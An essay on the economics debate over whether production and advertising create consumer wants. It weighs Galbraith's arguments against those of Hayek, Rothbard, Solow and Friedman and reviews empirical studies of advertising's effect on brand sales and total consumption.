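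Hayek's example of literature does not refute the circularity argument. He said that Galbraith's reasoning could demonstrate "the worthlessness of literature". That is true of the origin argument, but the circularity argument concerns only what justifies production, so it cannot show that anything is worthless. In Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, David Henderson calls Hayek's criticism of Galbraith the most fundamental. Yet a paragraph earlier he quotes Galbraith's remark about the bizarre and immoral origins of wants, which shows that Galbraith's argument did not require wants to be original.

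Literature does, however, expose another weakness in the circularity argument, which applies only where the same process creates and satisfies a want. The result depends on what counts as the same process. The firm that sold Hayek a copy of *Emma* need not have given him his taste for Austen. He may have got it from a teacher or a friend, and in any case he got it from Austen's own writing, more than a century after her death. If each firm counts as a separate process, much of the book trade is not circular. If the process is production as a whole, which is what Galbraith was writing about, the argument covers nearly every want beyond Hayek's three innate ones, and it no longer distinguishes the want for a mouthwash from the want for a symphony.

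### What each side still needs

The country without novels creates a dilemma for an economist who judges production only by what people want. If he uses the wants people had before the printer arrived, novels get credit only for relieving boredom, and much of what rich countries have learned to produce since 1800 gets little credit either. If he uses the wants people had afterwards, novels pass the test, but so do cigarettes and anything else that firms can teach people to crave. He could say that novels are better for people than cigarettes, but then he is using a standard other than their wants.

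Hayek is not quite this economist. He calls works of art the "highest products of human endeavor", and he did not reach that judgement by counting wants. He could also defend the printer without claiming that novels made anyone better off. Robert Sugden argues in *Hayek, Buchanan and the justification of the market* that Hayek values the market as a system of individual freedom. This defence, like Hutt's defence of consumer sovereignty, does not depend on where wants come from. But anyone who defends the market this way cannot then cite rising consumption as proof that people are better off.

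Knight traced the problem to treating wants as fixed facts. If satisfaction is the only good, he wrote, no want is higher than another, and "that is better which is smaller and most easily appeased". Given that premise, critics who deplored the manufacture of new wants were right. He rejected the premise because he thought ordinary people chiefly want "more, and better wants".

In some cases, the economist can point to an earlier want that the producer did not create. A man who does not care for opera but wishes he did may buy a cheap seat to find out whether he can learn to like it. If he does, the opera house has satisfied his existing wish to acquire the taste. But children in a compulsory poetry lesson may have no such wish, and few of Listerine's customers can have wished to worry more about their breath. A seller can also influence the wish itself, as when a publisher advertises reading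 as the mark of a cultivated person.

Economists still face a version of this dilemma when people's choices contradict one another. *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2025) reviews how economists try to work out what is good for such people. One danger it identifies is that an economist who defines welfare in advance may violate normative individualism, roughly the principle that people's own judgement should decide what is good for them. But an economist who accepts every choice cannot allow for people's errors. The paper proposes a weakened form of consumer sovereignty called "consumer autonomy", and includes a plea for theorists to be explicit about their values.

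Galbraith needs a standard too, because his case for public spending depends on some wants mattering more than others, and the circularity argument does not rank them. He wrote of the right balance between public and private spending, "No test can be applied, for none exists," a sentence Rothbard criticized. Physical need could serve as a rough test, but novels, parks and most of what schools teach would fail it, as would tail fins on cars.

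### Two defences of Galbraith

Alexandre Chirat (2020), in *A reappraisal of Galbraith's challenge to Consumer Sovereignty*, argues that Hayek attacked a position Galbraith did not hold. Galbraith thought that all wants grow out of social life, so he could not have meant to separate inner wants from outer ones. He instead ranked wants by urgency, placing a house above a second car, for example, and used such rankings as a standard for policy. Chirat calls this approach "conventionalist". On his reading, Hayek is right that a taste for Jane Austen's novels is learned, but this is irrelevant to Galbraith's argument because a learned want can still rank high.

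Alexander Douglas (2016), in *Contrived desires, affluence, and welfare*, treats contrived wants as mistakes people make about their own preferences when they act on what they believe they prefer. Suppose an advertisement convinces a rich woman that she wants a new car, when by her own true preferences she would be just as well off with her old one. Her want is faulty because it rests on a false belief, and it would be no better if she had made the same mistake without the advertisement.

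A newly acquired taste for Austen need not be a mistake. Douglas borrows a model in which people have stable preferences for the things they make at home out of the goods they buy. On this model, someone might always have wanted an absorbing evening, and a novel gives her a new way to have one. So she can have a true preference for novels before she has heard of them.

Douglas uses this to defend an argument of Pigou's. Pigou favoured moving wealth from the rich to the poor because he thought the poor would get more satisfaction from it, and critics objected that nobody can compare two people's satisfactions. But if the rich woman's car serves only a mistaken want, a tax that deprives her of it leaves her no worse off by her own true preferences, so any benefit to the poor is a net gain and no comparison is needed. Douglas admits that a real tax would probably leave some of her real wants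 unsatisfied too, but he dismisses the worry that this loss might outweigh the poor person's gain as "turbocharged quibbling". Perhaps it is, but to dismiss it he has to compare the two people's satisfactions, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

Douglas and Chirat disagree about what is wrong with a contrived want. Douglas thinks a person who has one is mistaken about herself, which an orthodox economist can accept without changing his theory. Chirat replies that people can be mistaken in this way only if they have fixed preferences to be mistaken about, an assumption he thinks is inconsistent with Galbraith's view. He reads Galbraith as contradicting the logic of orthodox welfare economics, and he offers some historical evidence. In 1935 the Cambridge economist Richard Kahn called a buyer's attachment to a particular firm irrational if the buyer would lose no satisfaction when forced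 to switch to another. A critic answered the next year that such buyers merely lacked information. Galbraith discussed Kahn's idea in a 1938 paper but ignored the critic, so Chirat would be surprised if Galbraith had come to see contrived wants as misinformation by 1958.

Chirat is probably closer to what Galbraith meant. Still, Chirat has to treat Galbraith's own phrase "original with himself" as careless wording. Douglas can point to Galbraith's remark that advertisers influence only people who "do not already know what they want". But Galbraith's story of the man with the demons fits Douglas's reading badly, since nothing in it suggests that the man is wrong to think he wants silk shirts.

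Neither defence gives Galbraith quite the standard he needs. Advertisers help to form the conventions by which people rank wants, so they may be partly responsible for a ranking that puts a second car above a public library. Douglas has to assume that a person has true preferences underneath the ones she acts on. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise behavioural economists for similarly assuming that each person has an inner rational agent whose preferences economists can recover by correcting for errors. Neither defence revives the origin argument, because Chirat denies that Galbraith relied on it and Douglas replaces it with a different test.

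### Rothbard and the original Jones

Rothbard rejected Galbraith's premise that advertising can create wants, because each person must adopt for himself the values on which he acts. If advertisements determined what people want, he asked, how had Galbraith managed to resist them and write a book denouncing them? This objection refutes only the view that advertising works on everybody. The women who adopted mouthwash in the 1920s did so themselves, but advertising still created the want.

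Rothbard also objected that Galbraith gives no standard for deciding which wants are "created" and which are legitimate. These are separate questions. A want is created if the person would not have had it without the production or promotion of the thing wanted. That may be hard to establish, but it does not require a moral standard. Deciding whether a want is legitimate does require one, and Rothbard was right that Galbraith had none to offer.

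Rothbard's next objection is better. He argued that firms have little reason to create wants when it is cheaper to find out what people already want and make it. Buyers already want a cleanser that saves them rubbing, but a firm that made a blue cleanser would have to teach them to want it for being the colour of the sky. He thought this explained why firms spend so much on market research. Many products are no doubt like the no-rub cleanser, and the circularity argument does not apply to them.

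But one can describe almost any new want as an old one. Mouthwash, for instance, appealed to its buyers' old wish to marry. A more useful question is what the seller did to the old want. The cleanser spares its buyers a chore they already disliked, while the mouthwash campaign gave readers a new worry and then sold them relief from it.

In a note, Rothbard asked about emulation, "where did the original Jones obtain his wants?" He argued that somebody must first have had each want as a genuine need of his own, or the explanation is circular. That does not follow, because the original Jones may have bought his car on a whim, and perhaps only the neighbours' envy made it matter much to anyone, including Jones. Rothbard added that consumers do the emulating, not producers. This is a fair point against anyone who blames producers for emulation, but Galbraith had already separated emulation from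 advertising.

### Schools and governments create wants too

Both Hayek and Rothbard thought that Galbraith applied one rule to business and another to the state. The schoolteacher in Hayek's example was a public employee. Rothbard pointed to the press agents and public-service commercials that governments pay for, and described how an agency can spend tax money persuading taxpayers to give it more. Galbraith wanted the government to spend more on education partly because it would increase people's literary and artistic demands. Rothbard concluded that if created wants count for less, one could use Galbraith's reasoning to argue for moving money out of government and into private hands.

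Knight had made a similar comparison. According to Hart's *Frank Knight* (2011), Knight thought it a fundamental weakness of markets that they tend "to produce wants for goods rather than goods for the satisfaction of wants". But he found persuasion "definitely more sinister" in politics, where advocates appeal to people in the mass and people also decide in the mass.

Rothbard thought the market had a safeguard that politics lacks, because someone who buys a no-rub cleanser and still has to rub will not buy it again. This safeguard works for cleansers but is weaker for a mouthwash sold on the suggestion that bad breath keeps women single. A woman who used it and remained single could not as easily find out whether her breath had ever been the problem.

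Galbraith's best reply is to accept that the circularity argument applies to public services too. If people want good schools because they went to good schools, that want does not by itself justify the schools, but there are other justifications. Children who learn to read can follow a contract and find better work. Immunisation prevents deaths, even if few people wanted it before the government publicised it.

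But private goods can be defended in the same way. A refrigerator keeps food fresh even if an advertisement persuaded its owner to buy it. If neither side may appeal to wants it has created, Galbraith has to compare what another school would do for people with what they would lose by paying for it, and the circularity argument does not help him make that comparison.

Knight thought people could make such comparisons only by discussing them. As Hart explains, Knight held that values arise as solutions to conflicts of interest and that a community reaches them by reasoning together, so economists could not find them by adding up individual desires. But political discussion includes a great deal of the persuasion he called sinister. A town might vote for a library after a year of open argument, or after a year of posters paid for by the library's builders. The result could be the same, but it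 would be good evidence that the library was worth the money only if it followed the open argument.

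## Whether producers influence wants or determine them

Hayek also complained that "production creates the wants" could mean either that producers help to make the surroundings in which people discover what they like, or that a producer deliberately fixes what a particular person will want. He noticed that Galbraith never used a word as plain as "determine", and wrote instead that wants are "dependent on" production or the "fruits of" it. Hayek could not tell whether Galbraith was confused or had chosen ambiguous words to make his conclusion look plausible.

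Hayek accepted that producers influence wants. He wrote that people without settled habits tend to find out what they want by looking at what their neighbours do and at goods in shops, catalogues and advertisements, then choosing what they like best. Every producer tries to influence that choice. But producers do not coordinate their efforts, and together they supply only one part of the environment that shapes people's tastes. He concluded that no producer can "in any real sense" determine what people want.

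Suppose a woman is looking for a winter coat. Her mother taught her to buy wool, her colleagues have started wearing long coats, and she has looked in the windows of four shops. Each shopkeeper has probably affected what she wants, but none could have made sure she would want his coat.

### What Hayek conceded

Hayek wrote that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. He conceded more here than it seems, because he had argued a few paragraphs earlier that a taste for poetry is just as valuable if a teacher instilled it. If the origin of a want never matters, it should not matter even when a producer has completely determined the want. So Hayek must have thought that something goes wrong when the same firm determines a want and sells the product that satisfies it, though he did not say what.

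The most likely answer is that people's purchases would no longer be evidence that producers had served them. When the woman buys a coat, her purchase is some evidence that the maker has served her, because she might have refused it. A firm that could determine her wants would make the sale whatever it produced. Treating that sale as evidence would be like a teacher dictating the answers to an exam and then taking the marks as proof that the class had learned something. This is a form of the circularity argument, so Hayek's concession supports that argument but not the origin argument.

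But if a firm has a great deal of influence over what people want, though not complete control, what they buy is still evidence, only weaker. Hayek writes as if Galbraith had shown nothing unless he showed that producers determine wants. On the most natural explanation of Hayek's concession, partial influence should make Galbraith's conclusions partly valid.

Hayek could reply that even a small power to refuse a product may be enough to make a firm respond to its customers. If nine in ten of a shop's customers return out of habit, the shop still has to please the tenth when its profit depends on him. This is often true, but it depends on how many customers are ready to refuse and how much the firm would lose if they did.

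Hayek's denial that producers determine wants rests on four conditions:

1. Each seller has rivals who are trying to make their own products more attractive.
2. Many influences besides sellers act on the consumer.
3. Consumers learn from one another's example, which Hayek thought much more powerful than pressure from any one producer.
4. Each consumer can still choose among all the offers.

All four were broadly true of America in 1961, and together they make it very hard for one firm to dictate what anyone wants. They do less to limit what sellers can do collectively. If all four shopkeepers tell the woman that last year's coat is out of date, their rivalry affects which of them sells her a new one, but not whether she thinks she needs it.

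The example of other consumers can also work in the advertisers' favour. Hayek imagines each consumer exposed to pressure from only one producer, and says the example of his fellows would soon offset the harm. It would if his fellows had listened to different producers, but if they had all listened to the same one, they would pass its message on. Hayek comes close to this point when he observes that consumers swayed by some producers then influence other consumers.

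### The revised sequence

Six years after Hayek's article, Galbraith (1967) described more fully in *The New Industrial State* what he thought producers could do. Economists, he wrote, believed in an "accepted sequence", in which instructions pass from the consumer to the market and then to the producer. He thought large corporations had partly reversed it. In the "revised sequence", the firm decides what to make, sets the price, and then manages its customers so that enough of them buy.

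His explanation begins with technology. Ford took about three and a half years from deciding to produce the Mustang to producing the first model. A firm that commits money for that long wants to know what it can charge, but control over prices is of little use if people don't buy, so the firm tries to manage demand as well. Besides advertising, it has designers give a car new features so that salesmen will have something to talk about.

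In Galbraith's account, a firm keeps the same selling methods from year to year while its sales are growing. If sales slip, it changes the advertising, the design or the product itself, and keeps experimenting until sales recover. Its rivals then lose customers and do the same. This produces a rough balance in which every firm that can afford to compete this way keeps a fairly reliable share of the market. Packard and Studebaker could not afford to keep redesigning their cars, and they disappeared.

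This sounds much like the accepted sequence. If a firm keeps changing its car until people buy it, one could say that the customers are managing the firm. Galbraith's account differs because the firm can either alter the car to suit its customers or alter the advertising until they like the car, and it will tend to do whichever costs less.

He also limited the claim in ways his critics often overlooked. The revised sequence applied only to what he called the planning system, roughly the thousand largest corporations, which by his account produced more than half of industrial output. The accepted sequence still held among the millions of small firms and farms outside it. Even inside it, the consumer "can still reject persuasion". He held that both sequences went on at once, as in a reversible chemical reaction. The shift of decisions from buyers to firms was "by no means complete", he wrote,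 but he still thought it important.

Galbraith added that firms manage people in the mass. Anyone determined enough can ignore the advertisements, and Ford's plans will survive as long as not too many people do. Since Ford does not need any particular consumer, this partly answers Hayek, who had denied that particular producers can determine the wants of particular consumers. But steady sales do not show that a firm controls its customers. A baker can predict how much bread a town will buy next week without having any power over how much people want.

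Even this limited claim makes trouble for the textbook account of how people spend their money. In that account, a consumer divides his spending so that the last dollar brings the same satisfaction wherever it goes. For cars and housing,

$$\frac{MU_{\text{cars}}}{p_{\text{cars}}}=\frac{MU_{\text{housing}}}{p_{\text{housing}}}$$

where $MU$ is marginal utility and $p$ is price. If the last dollar spent on cars brings less satisfaction, the consumer should spend less on cars and more on his house. Galbraith pointed out that General Motors can restore the balance too, with a selling campaign that raises $MU_{\text{cars}}$. An economist who later finds the two sides equal cannot tell which of these happened. The point needs only influence, so Hayek's denial of determination does not touch it.

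Galbraith goes too far when he turns to politics. Once we accept the revised sequence, he says, the case for leaving the consumer free from government interference "evaporates", because the freedom really belongs to the seller. But by his own account consumers can still refuse, so a government can still take some freedom from them. A law against false claims for a slimming drug restricts only the seller, while a ban on the drug also restricts people who would have bought it after hearing the truth.

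### The Edsel and other tests

Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the book in *The Public Interest* in the autumn of 1967. In an extract in *Friedman on Galbraith and on Curing the British Disease* (1977), he asked whether salesmanship has freed the large corporation "from the need to meet a market test". Galbraith had said that salesmanship gives the firm "decisive influence" over its revenue. Solow thought the question was hard to answer for anyone who insists on evidence, and said that Galbraith offered none. Robert Heilbroner, who admired the book, had made a similar complaint in *The New York Review of Books* that June, saying it lacked the "solid empirical demonstration" that would have convinced him.

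Galbraith's critics liked to cite the Edsel, a car that Ford launched in 1957 with a great deal of publicity and gave up two years later because too few people bought it. Textbook writers used it to show that consumers were sovereign after all. The Edsel's failure does refute the claim that a big company can make people want whatever it builds, but by 1967 Galbraith was making a weaker claim. In a note to a later edition, he replied that the Edsel proved only that demand management "doesn't work perfectly". He thought the car was famous because its failure was so exceptional.

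The British economist James Meade, who found "a very important core of truth" in the book, answered that there were many less dramatic failures. The Edsel alone cannot settle this, because we would need to know how often heavily promoted products fail and how often similar products fail without the promotion. It also shows nothing about the taste for cars in general, since most people who turned it down presumably bought another car.

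Frank McFadzean, writing about how the Shell oil group planned, had better examples. He said that none of the group's forecasts over the years had been right. He also noted that after the war people talked of British coal output reaching 220 million tons a year, but cheaper and more convenient fuels appeared. He thought nothing the Coal Board did would prevent a substantial fall in output. Coal lost customers to rival fuels, as Hayek would have expected.

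Econlib cites the declining American market share of General Motors, one of Galbraith's favourite examples, as evidence against him. His son James Galbraith, in a foreword to the 2007 edition of *The New Industrial State*, replied that the Japanese challenge did not prove that competitive markets rule, because it was one planning system moving into another's market. But Japanese cars still gave American buyers another choice, even if he was right about how Japanese industry worked. Two planners competing for the same customers satisfy Hayek's condition about rivals.

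Harold Demsetz tried to test Galbraith's theory statistically, though he complained that Galbraith's lively prose rarely yielded a hypothesis clear enough to test. He reasoned that if large corporations can protect their plans from disturbance, the firms that best fit Galbraith's description should have steadier results. He looked for industries with large firms, few competitors, heavy advertising, a lot of capital and military customers. Using data on 375 industries, he found no support for the theory. In *Searching for the New Industrial State*, he reports that the amount of capital an industry used had no relation to its stability in thirteen of eighteen comparisons.

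He also examined thirteen leading defence contractors, which should have been among the safest firms because the government was their main customer. Between 1949 and 1964 their returns to shareholders fluctuated about 21 per cent more than those of randomly chosen groups of thirteen companies.

These results count against the idea that big corporations had made themselves secure, but they are weaker evidence about producers' influence on wants. A defence company's shares can rise and fall with the prospects of war, whatever consumers want. Firms in unstable markets may also have the most reason to advertise. Advertising could then make their sales steadier than they would otherwise be, but still no steadier than other firms' sales.

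Milton Friedman, whose lecture of August 1976 gives the 1977 volume its title, argued instead that economists who studied advertising after *The Affluent Society* had tended to find that a very large part of it was informative. Like Rothbard, he also said that a firm does better to find out what people want than to try to change it. Galbraith agreed that classified advertisements and department-store displays inform people, but he thought hardly anyone needed an advertisement to learn that the American Tobacco Company sold cigarettes.

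Firms study their customers, but this fits both accounts. Galbraith opens his chapter on managing demand with a report from *Fortune* about Bristol-Myers. The company usually began with consumer tests and market research. It then worked out a marketing idea, sometimes with notions for the advertising campaign, and afterwards asked its laboratories for a product to match. Friedman could say that Bristol-Myers listened to its customers first, while Galbraith could reply that it planned the persuasion before it had anything to sell. To choose between them, we would have to know whether the researchers asked people what ailments they had or which promises they would believe.

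Friedman also tried to explain why Galbraith held his view so firmly without evidence. He thought Galbraith was a paternalist who wanted people with superior taste to guide everyone else. Such a person would find it convenient to believe that advertisers had manufactured ordinary tastes, since nobody would then have to respect those tastes. Friedman may have been right about Galbraith's motives, but they are not evidence about whether advertisers shape tastes. Hostility to Galbraith's politics doesn't explain the criticism either, because Solow, another critic, called himself "politically biased in favor of Galbraith".

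### "Less than sovereign"

In the introduction to the 1998 edition of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith gave his own account of how the dispute ended. At first the defenders of consumer sovereignty were "adamant, even angry", and the Edsel appeared in textbooks as a counterexample to his argument. The opposition mellowed over time, and he judged that economists now accepted that the consumer is "less than sovereign". He noted that the Edsel seemed to have disappeared from the textbooks.

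This overstates the change, since opinion had never been as one-sided as his story suggests. Heilbroner mentions a 1959 poll in which 41 per cent of economists mainly or totally agreed with *The Affluent Society*, and 38 per cent mainly or totally disagreed. In 1972 another reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that economists could concede that advertising helps guide what shoppers buy, but could not accept the whole Galbraithian system. Galbraith himself wrote in 1985 that the market still ruled in the textbooks, where his dissent had had only a modest effect.

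Hayek could have agreed that consumers are not completely sovereign, since any influence on their tastes limits their sovereignty, and he had said in 1961 that producers are one of many such influences. But he would have rejected the claim that large firms have a "decisive influence" over what they earn, and nothing in Galbraith's 1998 account suggests that economists had come to accept that claim.

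### A taste for buying

Even if no firm can control the taste for its own brand, sellers together may strengthen the taste for buying things. Solow doubted this, arguing that much advertising merely cancels other advertising. He defended the point in *The truth further refined* (1968), a reply to the economist Robin Marris, in a passage quoted in the blog essay *the sovereign and the sovereign consumer* (2012). If advertising did not cancel out, he wrote, nothing would stop the cigarette and detergent industries from both expanding until consumers could take on no more debt. He thought it was harder to move people from cigarettes to beer than from one brand of cigarettes to another, and much harder still to change how they divide their money among food, clothing, cars and housing.

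Galbraith called the idea of a wasteful deadlock "nonsense". He argued that if advertising can move customers between sellers of the same product, we must suppose that it can also move them between products. That does not follow. A small push may be enough to make someone switch between two almost identical brands of detergent, but few people will give up a bedroom to buy a better car because of an advertisement. He was more convincing when he said that even a firm with no competitors in its industry would have to advertise, because its customers could always spend their money on something else.

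A simple model shows why the amount that firms spend cannot settle this. Suppose two firms share a market in proportion to their advertising. If firm $i$ spends $a_i$ and the two together spend $A$, its sales are

$$S_i = T(A)\,\frac{a_i}{A}$$

where $T(A)$ is the total that customers spend on the product. When both firms spend $10 million, each has half the market. If one of them cuts its spending to $5 million, its share falls to a third, so neither dares to cut back alone. If both double their spending, each still has half. Solow's view is that $T$ then hardly changes, while Galbraith's is that it grows. The firms have a strong reason to advertise in either case.

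If $T$ grows for many products at once, buyers must find the extra money. Solow was right that advertisers compete for the same dollars and cannot all gain from one another. But they could all gain if people borrowed more, or at the expense of things that few people advertise, such as free time, savings and public parks. Solow treated the capacity to carry debt as a limit, but the 2012 essay objects that lenders later advertised debt as well.

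Galbraith thought the combined effect was large. Besides selling particular products, he wrote, advertising provides "a relentless propaganda on behalf of goods in general". Without it, people who already had plenty might have lost interest in getting more, and they would have worked and spent less reliably.

Producers may together increase a want without anyone planning it. Heilbroner described the planning in Galbraith's book as the "more or less uncoordinated efforts" of separate corporations, which is close to the phrase Hayek had used to argue that producers do not determine wants. On a street with twenty restaurants, each with a bright sign and a menu in the window, no restaurant can make anyone come in. Passers-by can choose among them or go home, and friends and family influence them too. All of Hayek's conditions hold, yet people who live nearby may come to eat out more often than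 they otherwise would, and the habit may spread as they copy one another.

There are reasons to expect the effect to be modest. A restaurant would gain little by paying to make eating out more popular, because its competitors would get most of the benefit. Some advertising discourages buying, as when a car maker advertises that its cars last twenty years. Banks advertise saving, and governments advertise too.

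Hayek's concession does not cover the restaurants, since none of them deliberately determines what anyone wants. But the circularity argument is about production as a whole, so it is enough that sellers together create some of the wants they satisfy, even without a deliberate plan. Hayek's second objection is therefore a good defence of a single firm accused of controlling its customers, but a much weaker defence of total output.

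How much this helps Galbraith depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a couple each work forty hours a week, but would work thirty-eight if there were no advertising. Then advertising accounts for the wants behind about a twentieth of what they earn, and its influence gives no reason to question the rest of their spending. If they would each work only twenty-five hours, the share is more than a third.

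## What the evidence says about advertising and wants

Economists have been measuring the effects of advertising for more than half a century. Most have asked whether a brand's advertisements sell more of that brand. Fewer have asked whether advertising makes a whole country spend more, and fewer still whether it leaves people better or worse off. The evidence about brands is the best, but it is the least relevant to Galbraith's argument, which depends mainly on total spending because he was attacking the case for total output.

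### What a rise in sales can mean

Suppose a coffee company runs an advertisement and sells a hundred more jars that month, each to a different buyer. Forty of the buyers would otherwise have bought another brand. Thirty wanted decaffeinated coffee and hadn't known anyone nearby sold it. Twenty buy this brand every few weeks, and the advertisement reminded them they had run out. The last ten had never cared for coffee, and now want it because the people in the advertisement looked contented. The advertisement created a want only in those ten, but the company's sales figures would be the same if it had done so in all hundred buyers or in none.

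Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) mention this difficulty in a footnote to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. If advertisements increase purchases, they may do so by saving people the trouble of searching, as the economist George Stigler argued in 1961, or by persuading them to buy things they do not need, as Galbraith argued.

Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, adds a "complementary" view to the persuasive and informative ones. *J.K. Galbraith's Challenge to the Accepted Sequence* explains that, in this view, people have stable tastes, perhaps for prestige, and advertising makes a product satisfy those tastes better. A woman might then start buying an advertised perfume even though her tastes haven't changed.

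Advertising may also work simply by reminding people of products. In *Ads as Cues*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025) reasoned that such reminders should most affect habitual buyers. They found support for this in American data on twenty kinds of heavily advertised goods that differ little between brands. Habitual buyers already want the product and know it exists, so advertising's effect on them is poorly explained by either the creation of wants or Friedman's view that advertising mostly informs.

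### Selling a brand

It is hard to tell even whether advertising sells a brand, because firms advertise where and when they expect to sell. Sun-cream makers advertise in summer, when their sales would rise anyway.

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated the effect of television advertising on sales of 288 well-known brands of packaged goods, using data from more than 12,000 American shops between 2010 and 2014. They allowed for lasting differences between shops, the season, and national changes in demand from month to month, then looked at whether a brand sold better where and when people saw more of its advertising than usual. They argue that the remaining differences in advertising are close to accidental, because stations sell most of their slots in bulk and well in advance, so an advertiser often cannot get the week or the city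 it wants. As a check, they compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of the borders between television markets, and got nearly the same results.

They report each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by one per cent. The median was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. In their model, a brand with the median elasticity that permanently doubled its advertising would sell about one per cent more. The effect was clearly positive for 26 per cent of the brands and clearly negative for 7 per cent, but they could not distinguish it from zero for the other two thirds. When they did not adjust for place and time, the median was about twice as high.

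Much of this advertising lost money. Assuming that a manufacturer keeps 30 cents of each dollar shoppers spend, Shapiro and colleagues estimate that an average week's advertising was profitable for only 12 per cent of brands. They estimate that a brand's whole schedule, compared with no advertising at all, was profitable for 34 per cent. The second figure is quite uncertain, because for 58 per cent of brands the data were compatible with either a profit or a loss.

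Older experiments also found small effects. Between 1982 and 1988 researchers used cable television to show different amounts of advertising to randomly chosen households. Leonard Lodish and his colleagues summarised the results in 1995. Shapiro and colleagues give the average elasticity in that summary as 0.05 for established products. According to *Case Studies in Advertising*, about half of the tests of heavier advertising found no significant effect on sales. When advertising did work, it was usually because the firm had changed something besides the quantity, such as the message or the product.

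Researchers have since found ways to study individual households without running an experiment. *Leveraging Large Scale Granular Single Source Data for TV Advertising* (2025) relies on the nearly random order in which networks place advertisements within a programme. If two households each watch half of the same show, one may by chance see an advertisement that the other misses.

These results count against Galbraith's 1967 claim that salesmanship gives large firms "decisive influence" over their revenue. They suggest that the makers of soup and shampoo have very little such influence, and they support Hayek's view that no producer can determine what people want.

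The results also weaken Galbraith's 1958 inference that the size of firms' advertising budgets shows how much want creation is going on. If most brands spend more on advertising than it earns them, a large budget shows only that managers believe in advertising. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some managers may start with mistaken beliefs, while others may fear for their jobs if anyone shows that their campaigns lost money.

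But the study covers established brands of packaged goods, and Galbraith was at least as interested in cars and in new wants. It can't show what Listerine's advertisements did in the 1920s. Its method also removes any change that affects the whole country at once. If shampoo advertisements across America together persuaded people to wash their hair more often, sales would rise everywhere, and the study's estimate of advertising's effect would exclude the rise as a national trend.

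The figures for rival brands bear more directly on the dispute between Solow and Galbraith over whether advertising merely cancels out. When its chief competitor advertises more, a brand should lose sales if advertising mainly takes customers from rivals, but gain sales if it spreads a taste for the product. Shapiro and colleagues found a clear loss for about 10 per cent of brands, a clear gain for another 10 per cent, and no clear effect for the rest.

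### Raising total spending

Results for individual brands do not show whether advertising raises a country's total consumption, since one firm may gain sales at a rival's expense. Jung's *The macroeconomic relationship between advertising and consumption* suggests that if advertising does raise total consumption, the money comes out of saving.

Advertising and consumer spending tend to rise and fall together. But firms often set their advertising budgets as a percentage of past sales, so a boom in spending will increase advertising even if the advertising has no effect. Economists have tried to work out which causes the other by looking at which changes first.

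*Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* (Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee, 1980) describes a 1972 study in which Richard Schmalensee tested whether advertising drives consumer spending. He took equations that explained American consumption in each quarter and added, one at a time, advertising in the previous quarter, the same quarter and the next. If advertising drives spending, the previous quarter's advertising should explain it best. The next quarter's did best and the previous quarter's did worst, so he concluded that spending drives advertising. In 1980 he and his co-authors pointed out that he had not checked whether the differences were larger than chance would produce, and that advertising and spending could be influencing each other.

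They replaced it with a forecasting test that Clive Granger had proposed. Suppose someone forecasts consumption $C$ from its own past, and then tries again using past advertising $A$ as well. In Granger's sense, advertising causes consumption if the second forecast is better:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(C \mid \text{past } C,\ \text{past } A) < \mathrm{MSE}(C \mid \text{past } C)$$

where MSE is the average squared error of the forecast. They built their models on American data from 1956 to 1970 and tested them on the five years that followed, so that a model could not succeed merely by fitting numbers it already contained. Past advertising reduced the error in forecasting spending on goods by only 5 per cent, which could easily have been luck. Past spending reduced the error in forecasting advertising by 26 per cent.

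Jung reports Ernst Berndt's objection that the advertising figures were seasonally adjusted, which can bias tests of this kind. Ashley and colleagues had noticed the problem, but they expected the bias to favour the conclusion that advertising causes consumption, and they did not reach that conclusion. A more serious limitation, which they also mention, is that their techniques were not suited to finding very long-run effects through "induced cultural change". Galbraith was largely writing about such effects.

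A forecasting test can also err in Galbraith's favour. Toy makers advertise in November, before people do their Christmas shopping, so a forecaster who knew nothing about Christmas could predict December's sales quite well from the advertisements, even if the advertisements had no effect on sales.

Later studies disagree. Seldon and Jung's *The Length of the Effect of Aggregate Advertising on Aggregate Consumption* (1995) found that in America between 1947 and 1988, advertising seemed to affect consumption for nine years. This is surprising because a survey cited by Ashley and colleagues had found that nearly all of a product's response to advertising comes within one year. Both findings could be right if people switch brands quickly but change their spending habits slowly.

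In *Galbraith on Advertising, Credit, and Consumption*, Lamdin (2008) reviewed the research on Galbraith's claim and ran his own tests on American data. He found that advertising and consumer credit both raised consumption by economically significant amounts. The credit result bears on Solow's point about the limits of consumers' debt.

By contrast, *The Impact of Advertising on Consumption* covers 27 industries in five European Union countries over nine years. It reports that consumption influences advertising but not the reverse, and that firms' advertising mostly takes business from other firms. This is close to what Solow expected.

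The largest estimate comes from a mathematical model of the American economy that Molinari and Turino built in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*. They judged the earlier timing tests inconclusive, though they saw some evidence that advertising and consumption each drive the other. They fitted their model to quarterly data from 1976 to 2006 and used it to calculate what would happen if the government banned advertising.

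In their model, advertising makes people dissatisfied with what they already consume. If all firms advertise equally, a household's satisfaction from consumption depends, in simplified form, on

$$C-(1-\gamma)B$$

where $C$ is its consumption, $B$ grows with the amount of advertising, and $\gamma$ measures how far rival firms' advertisements cancel one another. If $\gamma$ is one, they cancel completely and nobody's demand changes, as in Solow's argument. If $\gamma$ is zero, they don't cancel at all. Molinari and Turino estimated $\gamma$ at 0.593, so about two fifths of the effect survives the competition between firms.

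They estimated that advertising raises consumption by 6.8 per cent and hours of work by 11 per cent. If so, a couple who each work forty hours a week would each work about thirty-six without advertising. But the estimates are very imprecise. The 90 per cent probability range for hours is 1.6 to 25.3 per cent, so without advertising each of them might work anywhere from thirty-two hours to more than thirty-nine. For consumption, the range is 0.4 to 17.3 per cent.

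Molinari and Turino write that their results are "in line with Galbraith's conjecture", but their model assumes that advertising persuades. It leaves out the possibility that advertisements tell people about a product or remind them to buy it, so the data could not have favoured those explanations. Their figures are best read as an estimate of how large the effect would be if Galbraith were right about how advertising works.

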